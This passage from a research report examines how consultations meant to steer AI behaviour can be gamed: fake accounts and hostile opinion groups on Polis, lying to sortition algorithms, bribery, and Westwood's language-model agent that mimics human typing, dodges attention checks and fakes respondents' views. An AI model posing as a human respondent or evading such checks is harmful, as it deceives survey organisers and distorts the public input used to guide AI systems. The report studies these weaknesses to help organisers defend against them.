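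| Support in group B | Before the attack | Accounts needed if 400 members vote | Accounts needed if 60 members vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Passes | 74 opponents | 11 opponents |
| 90% | Passes | 49 opponents | 8 opponents |
| 85% | Passes | 24 opponents | 4 opponents |
| 75% | Fails | 109 supporters | 17 supporters |
| 70% | Fails | 211 supporters | 32 supporters |

In Anthropic's exercise, the average statement received roughly 70 votes per group, which is closer to the last column than to the one before it. The exercise had the protection of a closed panel, which an open conversation would lack. Anthropic took a set number of ideas from the top of the ranking, so pushing one statement out of the top would also have let in a lower-ranked one.

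### A hostile third group

The attacker may not need to join an existing group. If the fake accounts vote differently enough from everyone else, the software may place them in a group of their own. If it does, and 5% of this third group supports the statement, the score becomes 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.038. Even if groups A and B supported the statement unanimously, the statement could not score more than 0.05. The third group could also block any other statement in the conversation in the same way.

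It is hard to estimate how many accounts it would take to create an extra opinion group. One group in the Creative Commons poll had only four members, but only 25 people voted. In a conversation of 1,000 people, an attacker would probably need many more accounts to make three clusters fit the map better than two. There appears to be no published test of such an attack.

A third group can make a statement fail even if most of its members support it. If 85% of them agree, as in group B, the score is still only 0.65. With two equally supportive groups, a statement needs 85% agreement in each to reach 0.723, but with three it needs 90%, and with five 94%. A fixed cut-off therefore sets a stricter standard when the software finds more groups.

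The number of groups Polis reports is not very stable even when nobody interferes. Polis updates its groups throughout a conversation, starting each time from the previous result, so the final groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone in 112 conversations. The new number matched the reported one in 70 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in 9. An organiser who relied on the new numbers could have got a different list of winning statements, though Gelauff does not argue that the new numbers are more accurate.

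Blair and colleagues found an example of this sensitivity in votes from the 2007 French presidential election, in which 2,836 people marked every candidate they approved of. The Polis method ranked François Bayrou, a centrist with 47% approval, 11th out of 12 candidates, while both of the alternative scores they designed ranked him first. They then hid some of the votes, using a simulation of how Polis chooses what to show people. When they hid most of the votes, the Polis ranking was negatively correlated with the one from the full data. Their version of the method formed the groups only once, at the end, so Polis itself might do somewhat better. But the typical Polis conversation in the public collection they used had only 15.5% of its possible votes, which is in the range where the method performed poorly.

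### Which statements people get to see

Participants cannot pick which statement to vote on next, which slows an attacker who wants to reach a particular one. The median open-ended conversation in Gelauff's collection had 208 statements. If the software showed them in random order, an account would have to vote on about 100, on average, before the target appeared. Doing this by hand would be tedious, but an attacker could use a script.

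In fact, Polis favours some statements over others. The chance that a statement comes up next is proportional to its priority, for which Gelauff gives this formula:

priority = [(1 − *p*) × *a* × (1 + *E*) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−*S*/5))]²

Here *p* and *a* are the shares of voters who passed and agreed, with the same small adjustment as before. *S* is the number of votes so far, and *E* is higher for statements that help separate people on the map. The last term gives new statements a temporary boost.

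This formula makes early passes very damaging. Polis records an automatic "agree" from a statement's author, so, leaving *E* aside, a new statement starts with a priority of about 12.5. If the next five voters pass, its priority falls to about 0.08, whereas five disagreements would reduce it only to about 1. The five passes make the statement roughly 160 times less likely to appear next, so few people will see it and cast the votes that could raise its priority again. Gelauff describes this as a consequence of the design rather than an attack, and five confused but honest participants would have the same effect. However, someone could bury a rival's statement with five accounts that reached it first, and they would not have to wait long because Polis boosts new statements.

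The trick does not work when Polis gives all statements the same priority, as it did until January 2018 and, because of a bug, again between March 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic's exercise and Open Future's assembly both took place while weighted priorities were standard, though Anthropic had modified the software.

### What moderators can and cannot stop

Moderators can handle a flood of statements much better than a flood of votes. Under strict moderation, nobody sees a new statement until a moderator accepts it, so someone who submits 500 versions of one demand gains nothing unless moderators accept them. Under permissive moderation, statements appear immediately and moderators can remove them later. Of the 115 conversations for which Gelauff knew the policy, 59 used strict moderation. In the 112 conversations that he sorted by type, moderators rejected about 45% of the statements that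 participants wrote.

Fake accounts can still vote on any statement the moderators accept. A shorter list of statements gives each one more genuine votes, so its result is harder to change, but fake accounts also reach the statement they are targeting sooner.

Moderation also gives the organiser a lot of power. The median organiser in Gelauff's collection wrote 23 statements before the conversation opened, and 61% of organisers added more while it was running. Participants do not find out whether a moderator has accepted or rejected their statements. Nearly 10% of the statements that organisers added midway closely resembled one a participant had already submitted, while only 0.2% resembled one submitted later. Polis does not let organisers edit statements, so some organisers probably rejected a participant's statement and added their own version.

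Rejecting a statement can also change the groups, because the software then ignores all votes on that statement when it draws the map. An organiser who rejected every statement on one divisive topic could make the group that formed around that topic disappear, along with its veto.

Some evidence suggests that moderators mostly use this power sensibly. Gelauff compared rejected statements that had received at least ten votes before their removal with other statements from the same conversations. The rejected statements had less support, but mainly because more people had passed on them, which suggests that moderators were removing unclear or irrelevant statements rather than unpopular ones. But this comparison leaves out everything that moderators rejected before anyone could vote on it. Small and colleagues acknowledge that the platform depends on "benevolent moderators".

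### When every participant is genuine

If 24 real members of the patients' forum vote like group B on everything except one statement, they defeat that statement just as 24 fake accounts would.

In *Rules Before Oracles*, Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) simulated organised groups of this kind in a different system. Voters decide for or against a proposal and can write reasons or endorse other people's. There are too many reasons for anyone to read them all, so software selects a short list for each voter. The simulation had 1,000 voters and perfect authentication, so nobody could vote twice or forge an endorsement.

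Some of the voters then formed a coalition whose members all wrote separate items making the same few points. Without a coalition, the average list covered about 82% of the distinct points raised. This fell to 71% when the coalition made up 5% of voters, about 60% when it made up 10%, and 37% when it made up a quarter. Around four fifths of the loss came from members repeating the same points rather than from how much they wrote.

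These figures include the effect of a defence. The software gives a reason extra credit if its author links it to a popular one, and the defence makes this credit depend on how many different people have made the same link. Without the defence, a coalition of 5% reduced coverage to 59%, and one of 25% reduced it to 22%. The defence helped, but it did not restore the original variety. Against the largest coalition, a list chosen at random covered more of the points, 44%, but hardly anyone had endorsed many of its reasons.

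Syed and colleagues measured the variety of reasons that voters saw, not whether the coalition won. Their voters were computer programs with fairly simple habits, and Polis has no links between statements. The percentages therefore cannot be used to predict what would happen on Polis. But the simulation is a clear example of a small, organised minority crowding out other views even though every identity is real.

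### What organisers could do

Organisers can start by using Polis's existing identity settings. Single-use links would stop the attacker with private browser windows, if the organiser has a list of people to invite. Switching off the visualisation would make it harder to work out how to join a particular group, but honest participants would also lose a feature that some organisers value for its transparency.

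Gelauff recommends that organisers clean the data and regroup participants after the conversation closes, rather than rely on the groups that Polis reports. They can then merge duplicate records and check whether a result depends on the number of groups. These steps do not identify fake accounts, and organisers who try several analyses after seeing the votes may be tempted to keep the one they like best. They could reduce this temptation by publishing their rules for cleaning and grouping before the conversation opens.

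A different score could remove the advantage of creating a hostile group. Blair and colleagues propose replacing the single set of groups with many splits, one for each statement, between participants who agree with it and those who disagree. A statement's score is the average of how well it bridges these splits. In one version, called pairwise disagreement, a statement scores highly if many pairs of its supporters disagree with each other about other statements.

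Under this version, the group an opponent appears to belong to doesn't affect the score. If everyone votes on every statement, adding 24 opponents to 1,000 participants lowers a statement's score by about 5%, whether they blend in with group B or vote unlike anybody else. Under the Polis formula, the same 24 accounts would lower the score by about 6% if they joined group B, but by more than 95% if the software gave them their own group. The new scores were also much more robust than the Polis score when Blair and colleagues hid some of the French votes.

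Blair and colleagues did not test their scores against fake accounts, and they acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish strategic voting from real disagreement. An attacker could adapt by creating accounts that all support one statement but disagree on everything else, which would look like the broad agreement that the score rewards.

Organisers could also use the data they already have to calculate how many added accounts would reverse each statement's result, as in the table above, and publish that number beside the statement's score. A statement that four added accounts could have caused to fail deserves more votes, or at least a closer look at its existing votes, before anybody trains a model on the result. Organisers would have to repeat the calculation with different numbers of groups, because a statement that looks safe with two groups may fail with three.

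## Does random selection keep fakes and organised groups out?

In a civic lottery, the organisers choose at random whom to invite, whereas an attacker on an open Polis page decides how many accounts to create and when to use them. Random selection keeps out invented people very well and small organised groups almost completely. It works less well against large movements, because their members are as likely as anyone else to be invited and more likely to accept.

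### Two draws

Organisers mostly use civic lotteries to fill citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study an issue and recommend policy. DemocracyNext, which publishes a guide to running these assemblies, describes two draws. Organisers first pick between 2,000 and 30,000 people at random from a list and invite them by post, phone or email. Those who accept report their age, gender, education and so on, and form a pool. The organisers then draw the panel from this pool, subject to quotas such as "between 49 and 51 of the 100 members must be women".

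Suppose the pharmacy owner invents 201 people, each with an email address. None of them is on the list, so none can receive an invitation. The list serves as the trusted authority that Douceur thought necessary, because a registry office or postal service has already told people or households apart. The owner could still buy a real person's invitation. Organisers can make this harder by printing a single-use code in each letter and checking identity documents at the first meeting, which is much easier with 100 people than with 10,000.

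How easily one person could appear twice depends on the list:

| List | What one entry stands for | How one person could appear twice | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central population register | A person | Through an error in the register | People who have not registered |
| Municipal registers | A person | By registering a second home in another town | People who have not registered |
| Postal addresses | A household | By having a second home | People without a fixed address |
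| Phone numbers | A phone line | By having a second phone or SIM card | People without a phone |

Organisers can rarely choose freely between population registers and postal address lists. Gölz, Maly and colleagues (2025), in *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*, explain that the Nordic countries have central registers, while in Germany and Italy each municipality keeps its own. Britain and the United States have no register, so organisers there write to random households, using postal lists that under-represent rural, Hispanic and non-English-speaking households, among others. Any adult at the address can reply, so two people from the same household might volunteer. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, describe selection software that can prevent both from joining the same panel.

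Even when invitations go to phone numbers, having extra numbers gives a person little chance of joining the panel. Suppose a country has 50 million mobile numbers and the organisers text 20,000 of them. Each number has a 1 in 2,500 chance of being invited, so somebody with 100 SIM cards has about a 4% chance of getting at least one invitation. If one volunteer in ten gets a seat, that person's chance of joining the panel is about 0.4%. On an open Polis page, the same person could use 100 email addresses to get 100 votes.

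Municipal registers create a different weakness. German organisers have to ask each municipality separately for access to its register, so for an assembly on nutrition they wanted to send 20,000 letters to residents of no more than 80 municipalities. Gölz and colleagues designed ways to do this while giving every resident the same chance of an invitation. But a group whose members all live in one town will usually receive no letters and occasionally a great many. The damage is limited because many municipalities are reluctant to let organisers contact more than about a tenth of their residents.

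### Who says yes

The patients' forum from the earlier example has 201 members. In a country with 50 million adults, 20,000 invitations reach one adult in 2,500, so the chance that any member of the forum receives a letter is about 8%.

A movement that includes 1% of the population is in a much stronger position. Of 20,000 letters, about 200 go to its members. If all 200 accept, while only 5% of the other 19,800 people do, there will be 200 volunteers from the movement and 990 from everyone else. The movement's share of the volunteers is

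0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.01 / 0.0595 ≈ 17%.

Every volunteer is a real person who received a fair invitation, but the movement's share of the volunteers is 17 times its share of the population. If only half its members accepted, it would still make up about 9% of the volunteers.

An acceptance rate of 5% is realistic. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, found a median of 4% among 343 cases in an OECD database, with nine in ten cases below 11%. The figures are not strictly comparable, because acceptance can be counted at different stages. Organisers of a British assembly on Brexit in 2017 contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 were interested in principle and 1,155 agreed to enter the draw, so they could have reported either 55% or 23%.

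The lower the acceptance rate among everyone else, the more a committed minority gains:

| Acceptance rate outside the movement | Movement's share of volunteers if all its members accept |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50% |
| 2% | 34% |
| 4% | 20% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 11% | 8% |
| 23% | 4% |
| 44% | 2% |

Texting random phone numbers protected Taiwan's assembly less than it might seem, because about one in a hundred messages in 2024 drew a valid reply (the top row of the table). Nothing suggests that a movement took advantage of the low reply rate, and half a million people rarely act together.

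Organisers can raise the acceptance rate by paying members, covering childcare, or knocking on the doors of people who have not replied. Spada and Peixoto note that an assembly in Georgia reached 44% and one in Bologna 17.5%, but they doubt that making assemblies permanent would solve the problem, since a permanent one in Belgium got only 3%. Compulsory service doesn't fully solve it either, because American juries still contain too many white, older and educated people.

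DemocracyNext suggests that community organisations hand out extra invitations to people who rarely reply, with the second draw still random. This may well bring in people whom the post misses, but it could also make brigading easier, because each organisation decides which of its members get an invitation. An organiser worried about brigading would do better to send extra letters to random addresses in the same neighbourhoods, which DemocracyNext's guide also recommends.

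### Why balancing the panel may not help

*The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), a survey of research, points out that volunteers tend to be older and better educated than the population. Quotas correct such imbalances in the second draw. But like weighting by age, they don't reduce the movement's share if its members are spread evenly across ages and genders. The movement then makes up 17% of the volunteers in every age and gender group, and so about 17% of any panel drawn from them.

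If the movement's members are spread unevenly across the quota groups, quotas can lower or raise its share of the seats. Suppose half the population is under 45, and outside the movement 2.5% of younger people and 7.5% of older people accept an invitation. If all the movement's members are over 45, reserving half the seats for each age group cuts the movement's share from 17% to 11%. If they are all under 45, the same quota raises it to 22%, because few other young people volunteer for the half of the seats reserved for their age group.

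Quotas also don't account for the reasons people decline. Spada and Peixoto list several from earlier research, including dislike of public meetings, a feeling of being bad at politics, and doubt that the assembly would change anything. No census records these, so organisers have no figures to match.

Organisers can instead balance the panel on opinion. In the earlier example of the rule on prescription doses, 40% of the public supports the rule. If everyone in the movement supports it, the pool contains 590 supporters and 600 opponents, so a random panel without a quota on opinion would be split almost evenly. If the organisers reserve 40 of 100 seats for supporters and 60 for opponents, the panel starts with the same balance as the public. The movement still holds about 14 of the supporters' 40 seats and may dominate their side of the discussion, but it cannot increase the number of seats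 supporters get.

*Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) describes a British panel near Manchester. The Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that organises random selection, recruited the members partly by lottery. The selection criteria included political views and concern about climate change, as well as age, ethnicity and occupation. When seven members had to be replaced partway through, the organisers used market research methods, so those seats no longer had the protection of a lottery.

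Opinion quotas require a reliable estimate of what the public thinks, which may be what the organisers hoped to learn from the panel. Barry, in *Integrating Polis with Citizens Assemblies*, suggests running a Polis conversation first and making sure that each opinion group has members on the panel. If that conversation is open, fake accounts could form their own opinion group, and organisers would then reserve seats for people in the pool who share its views. Barry also advises organisers to consider using a representative sample for the Polis stage, which would greatly reduce this risk.

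### Choosing among the volunteers

Quotas make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance of being selected, because people from groups that seldom volunteer have to be chosen at a higher rate. How unequal the chances become depends on the selection algorithm.

Before 2021, the Sortition Foundation used an algorithm that researchers call LEGACY. It added volunteers to a panel one at a time, choosing at random among those who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues tested it on ten real pools of volunteers. In the largest, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance of being chosen was 6.4%. LEGACY gave at least one of them a chance of no more than 0.03%. The people it almost never chose tended to have many traits that were common among the volunteers.

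Their replacement, LEXIMIN, raises the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer as far as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. It starts with a small collection of panels that meet the quotas and calculates the probability each panel needs for the volunteers' chances to be as equal as possible. It then adds another valid panel that would improve the result and recalculates, repeating this until no further panel would help. Finally, it draws one panel at random using those probabilities. In the pool of 1,727, this raised the lowest chance to 2.6%.

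The organisers of an assembly in Michigan turned these probabilities into a list of 1,000 numbered panels and picked one with lottery machines during a live event. Each volunteer could see how many panels included them, so someone on 47 panels had a 4.7% chance of being selected. This guards against organisers quietly choosing their friends, which identity checks on participants do not address.

But treating volunteers fairly does not make a panel representative of the public. An algorithm that treats all volunteers alike passes the movement's 17% share of the volunteers on to the panel. The same limit applies to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, which used LEXIMIN to draw a panel of 145 from people who had already rated AI answers. The panel met quotas on seven traits, but the draw could not correct for whatever had led those people to become raters.

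### Lying to get a seat

The second draw relies on what volunteers report about themselves, and lying can greatly increase a volunteer's chance of being selected. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a ten-person panel on climate policy. In the population, 80% are more concerned about climate change and 20% are less concerned, so the more concerned group gets eight seats and the less concerned group gets two. Of 100 volunteers, 96 are more concerned and only four are less concerned. A more concerned volunteer who tells the truth competes with 95 others for eight seats and has about an 8% chance of selection. If the same volunteer claims to be less concerned, they compete with four others for two seats, and their chance rises to 40%. If they are selected, people who really are less concerned lose one of their two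 seats.

People who care less about climate change are less likely to volunteer for a climate panel, so applicants can easily guess that claiming to care less will improve their chances of selection. Organisers cannot check whether the claim is true.

LEXIMIN can make the reward for lying much larger. Suppose half the seats must go to people worried about climate change and half to graduates. Most volunteers are worried graduates. The rest are unworried graduates and worried non-graduates, and no unworried non-graduate has volunteered. A panel can meet both quotas only if it has as many unworried non-graduates as worried graduates, so no worried graduate can be chosen. If one of them falsely claims to be an unworried non-graduate, each panel that includes the liar has room for one other worried graduate. LEXIMIN raises the lowest selection chances first, so in a large pool it puts the liar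 on every panel. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues proved that a lone liar can go from no chance to certain selection, and that a coalition can take almost half the seats.

They propose recruiting more volunteers, dropping quotas on the traits most skewed among volunteers, and using an algorithm that penalises very high chances of selection. With ten times as many volunteers in the ten-seat example, lying would raise a person's chance from 0.8% to about 5%, a gain of 4 percentage points instead of 32. Under LEXIMIN, however, a larger pool does not reliably help. Under the algorithms they proposed, liars' gains fell quickly as the pool grew, but in all eight real pools they studied, the two they tested left at least one volunteer with no chance of selection.

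Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, tried to avoid both extremes with an algorithm called Goldilocks. It minimises

(highest chance / average chance) + (average chance / lowest chance),

so it penalises chances that are far above the average as well as those far below it. In seven of nine real pools, the highest and lowest chances were both within 10% of the best that any algorithm could achieve. In four of the nine, however, the quotas were so tight that at least one volunteer was certain of a seat under every algorithm. Organisers could look for such cases before the draw and loosen the quota responsible.

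A newer proposal is to choose with equal probability among all panels that meet the quotas. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) describes this as drawing names at random, checking the quotas and starting again if the panel fails. Doing that literally would take far too long, but the paper's faster algorithm gives the same result and worked for 78 of 86 real lotteries. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about the pool, this method limits the gains from lying about as well as any algorithm can. However, it leaves some volunteers with very little chance of selection. Across the 47 lotteries used to compare the methods, the lowest chance was typically 0.8%, against 5.2% under LEXIMIN.

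None of these algorithms would stop a large movement from lying about its opinions. In the dosage example, suppose the movement's 200 volunteers all claim to oppose the rule. They and the 600 real opponents now compete for 60 seats, and the movement wins about 15 of them. The 390 other supporters take the 40 seats reserved for their side, so about 55 of the panel's 100 members really support the rule, compared with 40% of the public. The panel's organisers would have done better with no opinion quota, which would have produced about 50 supporters. The choice of algorithm makes no difference here, because the 200 liars look the same as the 600 honest opponents.

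Coordinated lying has probably not happened on any significant scale. Baharav and Flanigan report from conversations with organisers that people who lie mostly seem to act alone, usually by claiming to belong to a more marginalised group when this is hard to check. They add that this may change if assemblies become more important. An organiser could make lying harder by asking about opinions in the invitation survey without revealing which answers will affect selection, much as Anthropic hid the purpose of its screening questions. However, this would conflict with the usual practice of publishing the selection method.

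### How large a panel?

Even if everyone invited accepted and told the truth, a small panel could differ from the public by chance. If the public is evenly split on a question, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 members and 3 with 1,000. Spada and Peixoto found that the median assembly has 40 members, which gives a margin of about 15 points.

If 40% of the public supports the dosage rule, a random panel of 40 has about a 7% chance of containing a majority of supporters. With 100 members the chance is under 2%, and with 1,000 it is practically zero. But a larger panel does not reduce the movement's share of seats, which would be about 170 of 1,000, just as it was 17 of 100. A larger panel is also expensive to recruit. At an acceptance rate of 4%, finding three volunteers for each of 1,000 seats takes 75,000 invitations.

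People also influence one another once they start talking. If organisers seat 100 members at random at tables of ten, about six tables in seven will include somebody from the movement. Two panels can reach different conclusions simply because different people spoke up. Spada and Peixoto argue that organisers would need several independent panels to average this out. Running several would be affordable for a short online discussion but not for an assembly lasting several weekends.

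Some guides recommend that a panel adopt only proposals with about 80% support, and defenders of small panels cite this rule in response to complaints about sampling error. The rule makes it harder for a movement to get its own demand adopted, but it also lets 21 opponents block any proposal, so a movement with 17 seats needs only four allies to do so. Like Polis's group-aware consensus, a high threshold favours those who want to stop a proposal.

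A committed minority's share of the panel may also grow during the process, because its members have more reason to keep coming. If a fifth of the other members quit and nobody from the movement does, its share rises from 17% to 20%. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) presents an algorithm that chooses a panel likely to meet its quotas even after some members leave. This protects the balance only of traits that the organisers measured, such as age or education.

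### Pressure on the people chosen

Before the draw, a briber does not know whom to approach. De Azevedo and Gölz count this as an advantage of making the result as unpredictable as possible. After the draw, each member is valuable to a briber because there are so few. If 40 of 100 members support a rule, a briber needs to win over 11 opponents for a majority. At $10,000 each, this costs $110,000, far less than the American broadband industry spent on its campaign against net neutrality. A panel of 1,000 with the same split would require 101 bribes, or just over $1 million.

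Bribery is also riskier than creating fake accounts, because real people can report it. If each person approached has a 10% chance of telling the organisers, a briber who needs 11 people has about a 69% chance of being reported, and one who needs 101 almost certainly will be. Lobbying is harder to deal with, since a persuasive phone call or a friendly invitation to dinner may not break any rules.

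DemocracyNext therefore recommends keeping members' identities private until the process ends, and publishing them afterwards only if the members consent. It also wants small-group discussions to be private. Privacy protects members from harassment as well as bribes, but outsiders then cannot check whether the members are real people who received invitations. An independent auditor could compare the members with the invitation list without publishing any names.

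## Can a paid panel with quotas and weights stand in for a random sample?

A civic lottery for 1,000 people takes so many invitations that organisers who want a sample that size usually pay a survey company for a panel instead, as both Anthropic and Konya and colleagues did. These panels often give much the same answer as a random sample on broad questions, but they are less reliable on close questions, rare opinions and small groups. An organiser usually can't tell from the answers alone when a panel's results are wrong.

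### How people get onto a panel

People join the polling company YouGov's panel through search results, social media and affiliate websites, as its chief executive Shakespeare explains in *Reality Report* (2026). New members confirm an email address, and software checks their device and location for signs of a duplicate account or a disguised connection. Only members whom the software rates as high risk for either problem, presumably a minority of the panel, have to show a government identity document.

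When a panel member accepts an invitation, the software assigns them to whichever survey most needs a person with their profile. Because members do not pick their surveys, people from the patients' forum who happened to be on the panel would have no way to enter the survey about drug doses together.

A short survey pays 500 to 1,000 points, according to YouGov's *About our panel*, and American members need 25,000 points before they can redeem any. That takes at least 25 short surveys, which gives YouGov time to watch the account. Before paying, YouGov also checks whether the same bank details appear on several accounts. These checks work best against people who want money, but the pharmacy owner wants votes and would never need to redeem the points.

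People who never join a paid panel have no chance of being selected, and members' chances vary with how often they answer invitations and how rare their profile is. Quotas can set how many women under 35 take part, but they can't ensure that those women resemble the many others who would never sign up to give opinions for points.

Nobody can volunteer for Pew Research Center's randomly recruited panel, and cheating on it would earn little. Pew's *Q&A* with its head of methods, Courtney Kennedy, calculates that someone with five automated accounts on opt-in panels, each completing 200 surveys a day at $1 a survey, would make $30,000 a month. The same software would earn about $22 a month on Pew's panel, where a member answers fewer than two surveys a month for an average of $11 each. The larger figure is probably too high, because it assumes that no company notices an account completing 200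 surveys a day, but opt-in panels still give cheats a stronger incentive.

Random recruitment does not guarantee a good poll. Kennedy acknowledges that some probability-based polls in recent elections were far off because pollsters weighted them badly.

### Respondents who agree with everything

Pollsters use the term "bogus respondents" for people who rush through a survey for the reward without trying to answer truthfully. They tend to choose positive answers such as "yes" or "approve". Suppose 5% of a sample gives a positive answer to every question. If half of the genuine respondents support a policy, the survey will show 52.5% support, which is a small error. The error is much more serious for a rare belief, because one that 1% of genuine respondents hold will appear to be held by almost 6% of the sample.

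In Pew Research Center's experience, opt-in polls can match random samples on what all adults think of the president, but they produce errors about young adults and about rare behaviour and beliefs, such as support for political violence. In a consultation that ranks statements, people who agree with everything do less damage near the top of the ranking, because they raise support for every statement.

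Bogus respondents are hard to remove. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) compares three methods on a Pew survey of 11,114 American adults from opt-in sources, fielded in November 2024. The first used trap questions, which catch people who are not reading. The second used Sentry, a system from the survey company CloudResearch that screens respondents before the survey starts. The third checked the names and contact details that some respondents had given against a national file of registered voters.

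Mercer judged the methods by how often the remaining respondents agreed regardless of the question, how good their written answers were, and how much the order of the options affected their choices. He also checked how each method changed estimates of turnout and vote choice in the presidential election. Removing bogus respondents generally improved the data, but no method did so reliably, and matching against the voter file increased error because it removed genuine people. Some real adults are missing from a voter file because they never registered, and others will not give a pollster their name. An organiser who keeps only people with a confirmed identity may therefore get a sample with fewer bogus respondents that is also less like the public.

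Estimates of the share of bogus respondents vary widely. CloudResearch has put fraudulent or unusable responses at 30% to 40% of the total. Shakespeare reports that YouGov compared 12 panel providers in November 2025 and found an industry fraud rate "as high as 16%", against 0.6% for YouGov itself. Both companies sell protection from the problem they are measuring, and one company may count responses that another would have screened out. The figures are not much use for estimating fraud in a particular exercise, but they suggest that the choice of supplier matters a great deal.

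### An AI agent that passes the checks

Older survey bots clicked at random or typed nonsense. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a much better one for *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025). The program reads a survey page, separates the questions from the answer options, transcribes any audio and describes any pictures. It then sends each question to a language model, along with an invented person's age, education, income and state, and the answers already given as that person. Finally, it enters the model's answer with plausible reading pauses, mouse movements and typing mistakes. Westwood used one prompt of about 500 words for all the main tests, mostly with OpenAI's o4-mini model.

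The agent faced 20 attention checks, such as instructions to select a particular answer, 300 times each. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. Westwood also tried tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. The agent declined 97.7% of them, which helped it pass as human. It was less convincing on state capitals, where it got about 75% right, a score Westwood considered unrealistically high for an ordinary respondent.

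When Westwood added an instruction to favour Republicans, the share of the agent's invented people who preferred the Republican candidate for president in 2028 rose from 38% to 97%. The share who called themselves Republicans hardly changed, so a pollster who checked the balance of parties in the sample would not have noticed the manipulation.

Westwood then calculated how many such agents could have changed which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 election. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents, and 10 to 52 agents would have been enough. So few were needed because the election was close. The dosage rule was much further from a majority and needed 201. But a consultation that scores hundreds of statements will have some near the cut-off, where a handful of accounts can change the result.

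Panel companies and researchers close to them objected to Westwood's conclusions. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that his paper shows only that an agent can complete a survey once somebody gives it the link. They say that to do damage on a real panel, the agent would also have to build and keep a credible account while the company tracked its device and behaviour across many surveys. They also complain that nobody can repeat the tests because Westwood withheld the code. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of the group works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

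They are right about what the experiment covered, and Westwood concedes that an attacker would need to create accounts and get them selected. But an attacker can do that part by hand, opening or buying an account, and then use software to answer the questions. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the researcher Litman found people buying and selling worker accounts for Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, in Facebook posts. A bought account comes with the history that a panel company uses to decide whom to trust.

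Verasight, another panel company, accepted in *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) that such agents are virtually undetectable in a survey, but presented the problem as one that companies can solve. CloudResearch agreed that building an agent no longer takes any programming skill, but considered organised human fraud the older and bigger problem.

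### How many respondents are really AI?

The most encouraging evidence for organisers comes from *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), a study that Prolific paid for. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. On MTurk, 11% to 16% of respondents appeared to be automated, compared with 1% or less on every other platform. The automated answers were poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts rather than language models. Prolific's chief executive, Bradley, concluded that the threat was "more hypothetical than empirical" for now.

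Prolific built the detector and funded the study. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that, in a test, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and wrongly flagged none of 124 humans. A detector that misses about 2% of agents could still catch all 125, and the test doesn't show how well this one would catch an agent designed to evade it. Westwood pointed out that outside researchers cannot test the detector because Prolific has not released it to them. The study also used respondents with high approval ratings, so its results may be too favourable for an organiser who accepts everybody.

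Independent evidence on Prolific supports the same conclusion. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) summarises a March 2026 study in which Çelebi, Exley and colleagues gave a video attention check to Prolific respondents and to AI agents. The agents passed in 17% of 240 runs, while 98% of the respondents passed. Even if every respondent who failed was an agent, agents made up at most about 2.4% of the sample, assuming they were no better at the check than the agents tested.

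*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants on each of seven platforms failed tests designed to expose AI agents, compared with 2.4% of people who took the tests in person. The rate on the worst platform is too high to dismiss, but some of the apparent agents were probably careless humans, since people who rush through paid surveys at home may fail more often than people whom a researcher is watching.

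Real participants who ask a chatbot for help are a separate problem. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) measured it more directly than earlier studies had. They persuaded 408 Prolific workers to share their ChatGPT histories and records of completed studies, and looked for conversations that took place during a study and helped to answer it. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT this way at least once, but they did so in only 1% of their 712,930 submissions, and that share did not rise detectably in more than three years.

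A smaller experiment, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) by Xu and Malkin, found more language model use, flagging 8% of Prolific participants and 84% of MTurk participants. Each platform had only about 50 participants, so the Prolific figure comes from four people, but the gap between the platforms is too large to be due to chance.

At a rate of 1%, ten people in a sample of 1,000 would have had help from ChatGPT. The rate could be higher in a democratic input experiment. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers were more likely to use ChatGPT in longer and better-paid studies, and consultations about AI tend to be both. Their volunteers also shared only their ChatGPT records, although three quarters of them used another AI service more than once a month. Someone running 50 false accounts would also have been unlikely to volunteer.

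In more than half of the affected submissions, participants used AI to answer a subjective question, such as one about an attitude or a preference. This is a particular problem in surveys about AI. If participants use ChatGPT to answer questions about how it should behave, OpenAI may mistake its own model's output for public opinion.

Platforms are better placed than organisers to fix this, because 5% of the workers produced 64% of the affected submissions, and a platform can track a worker across studies. So far, platforms have given workers little reason to stop. Researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of the submissions with AI help, including all 60 where the instructions clearly forbade it. About half of the affected submissions involved ratings, choices or exact answers, but Prolific's optional detector for this kind of help covers only open-ended questions, so it would not check an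 "agree" or "disagree" on Polis.

Concentrating on AI can also distract organisers from the quality of their human respondents. Gordon and colleagues found that companies with their own panels supplied better human respondents than marketplaces that combine many sources. This difference was several times larger than the effect of AI agents or AI help.

### What weighting fixes, and what it makes worse

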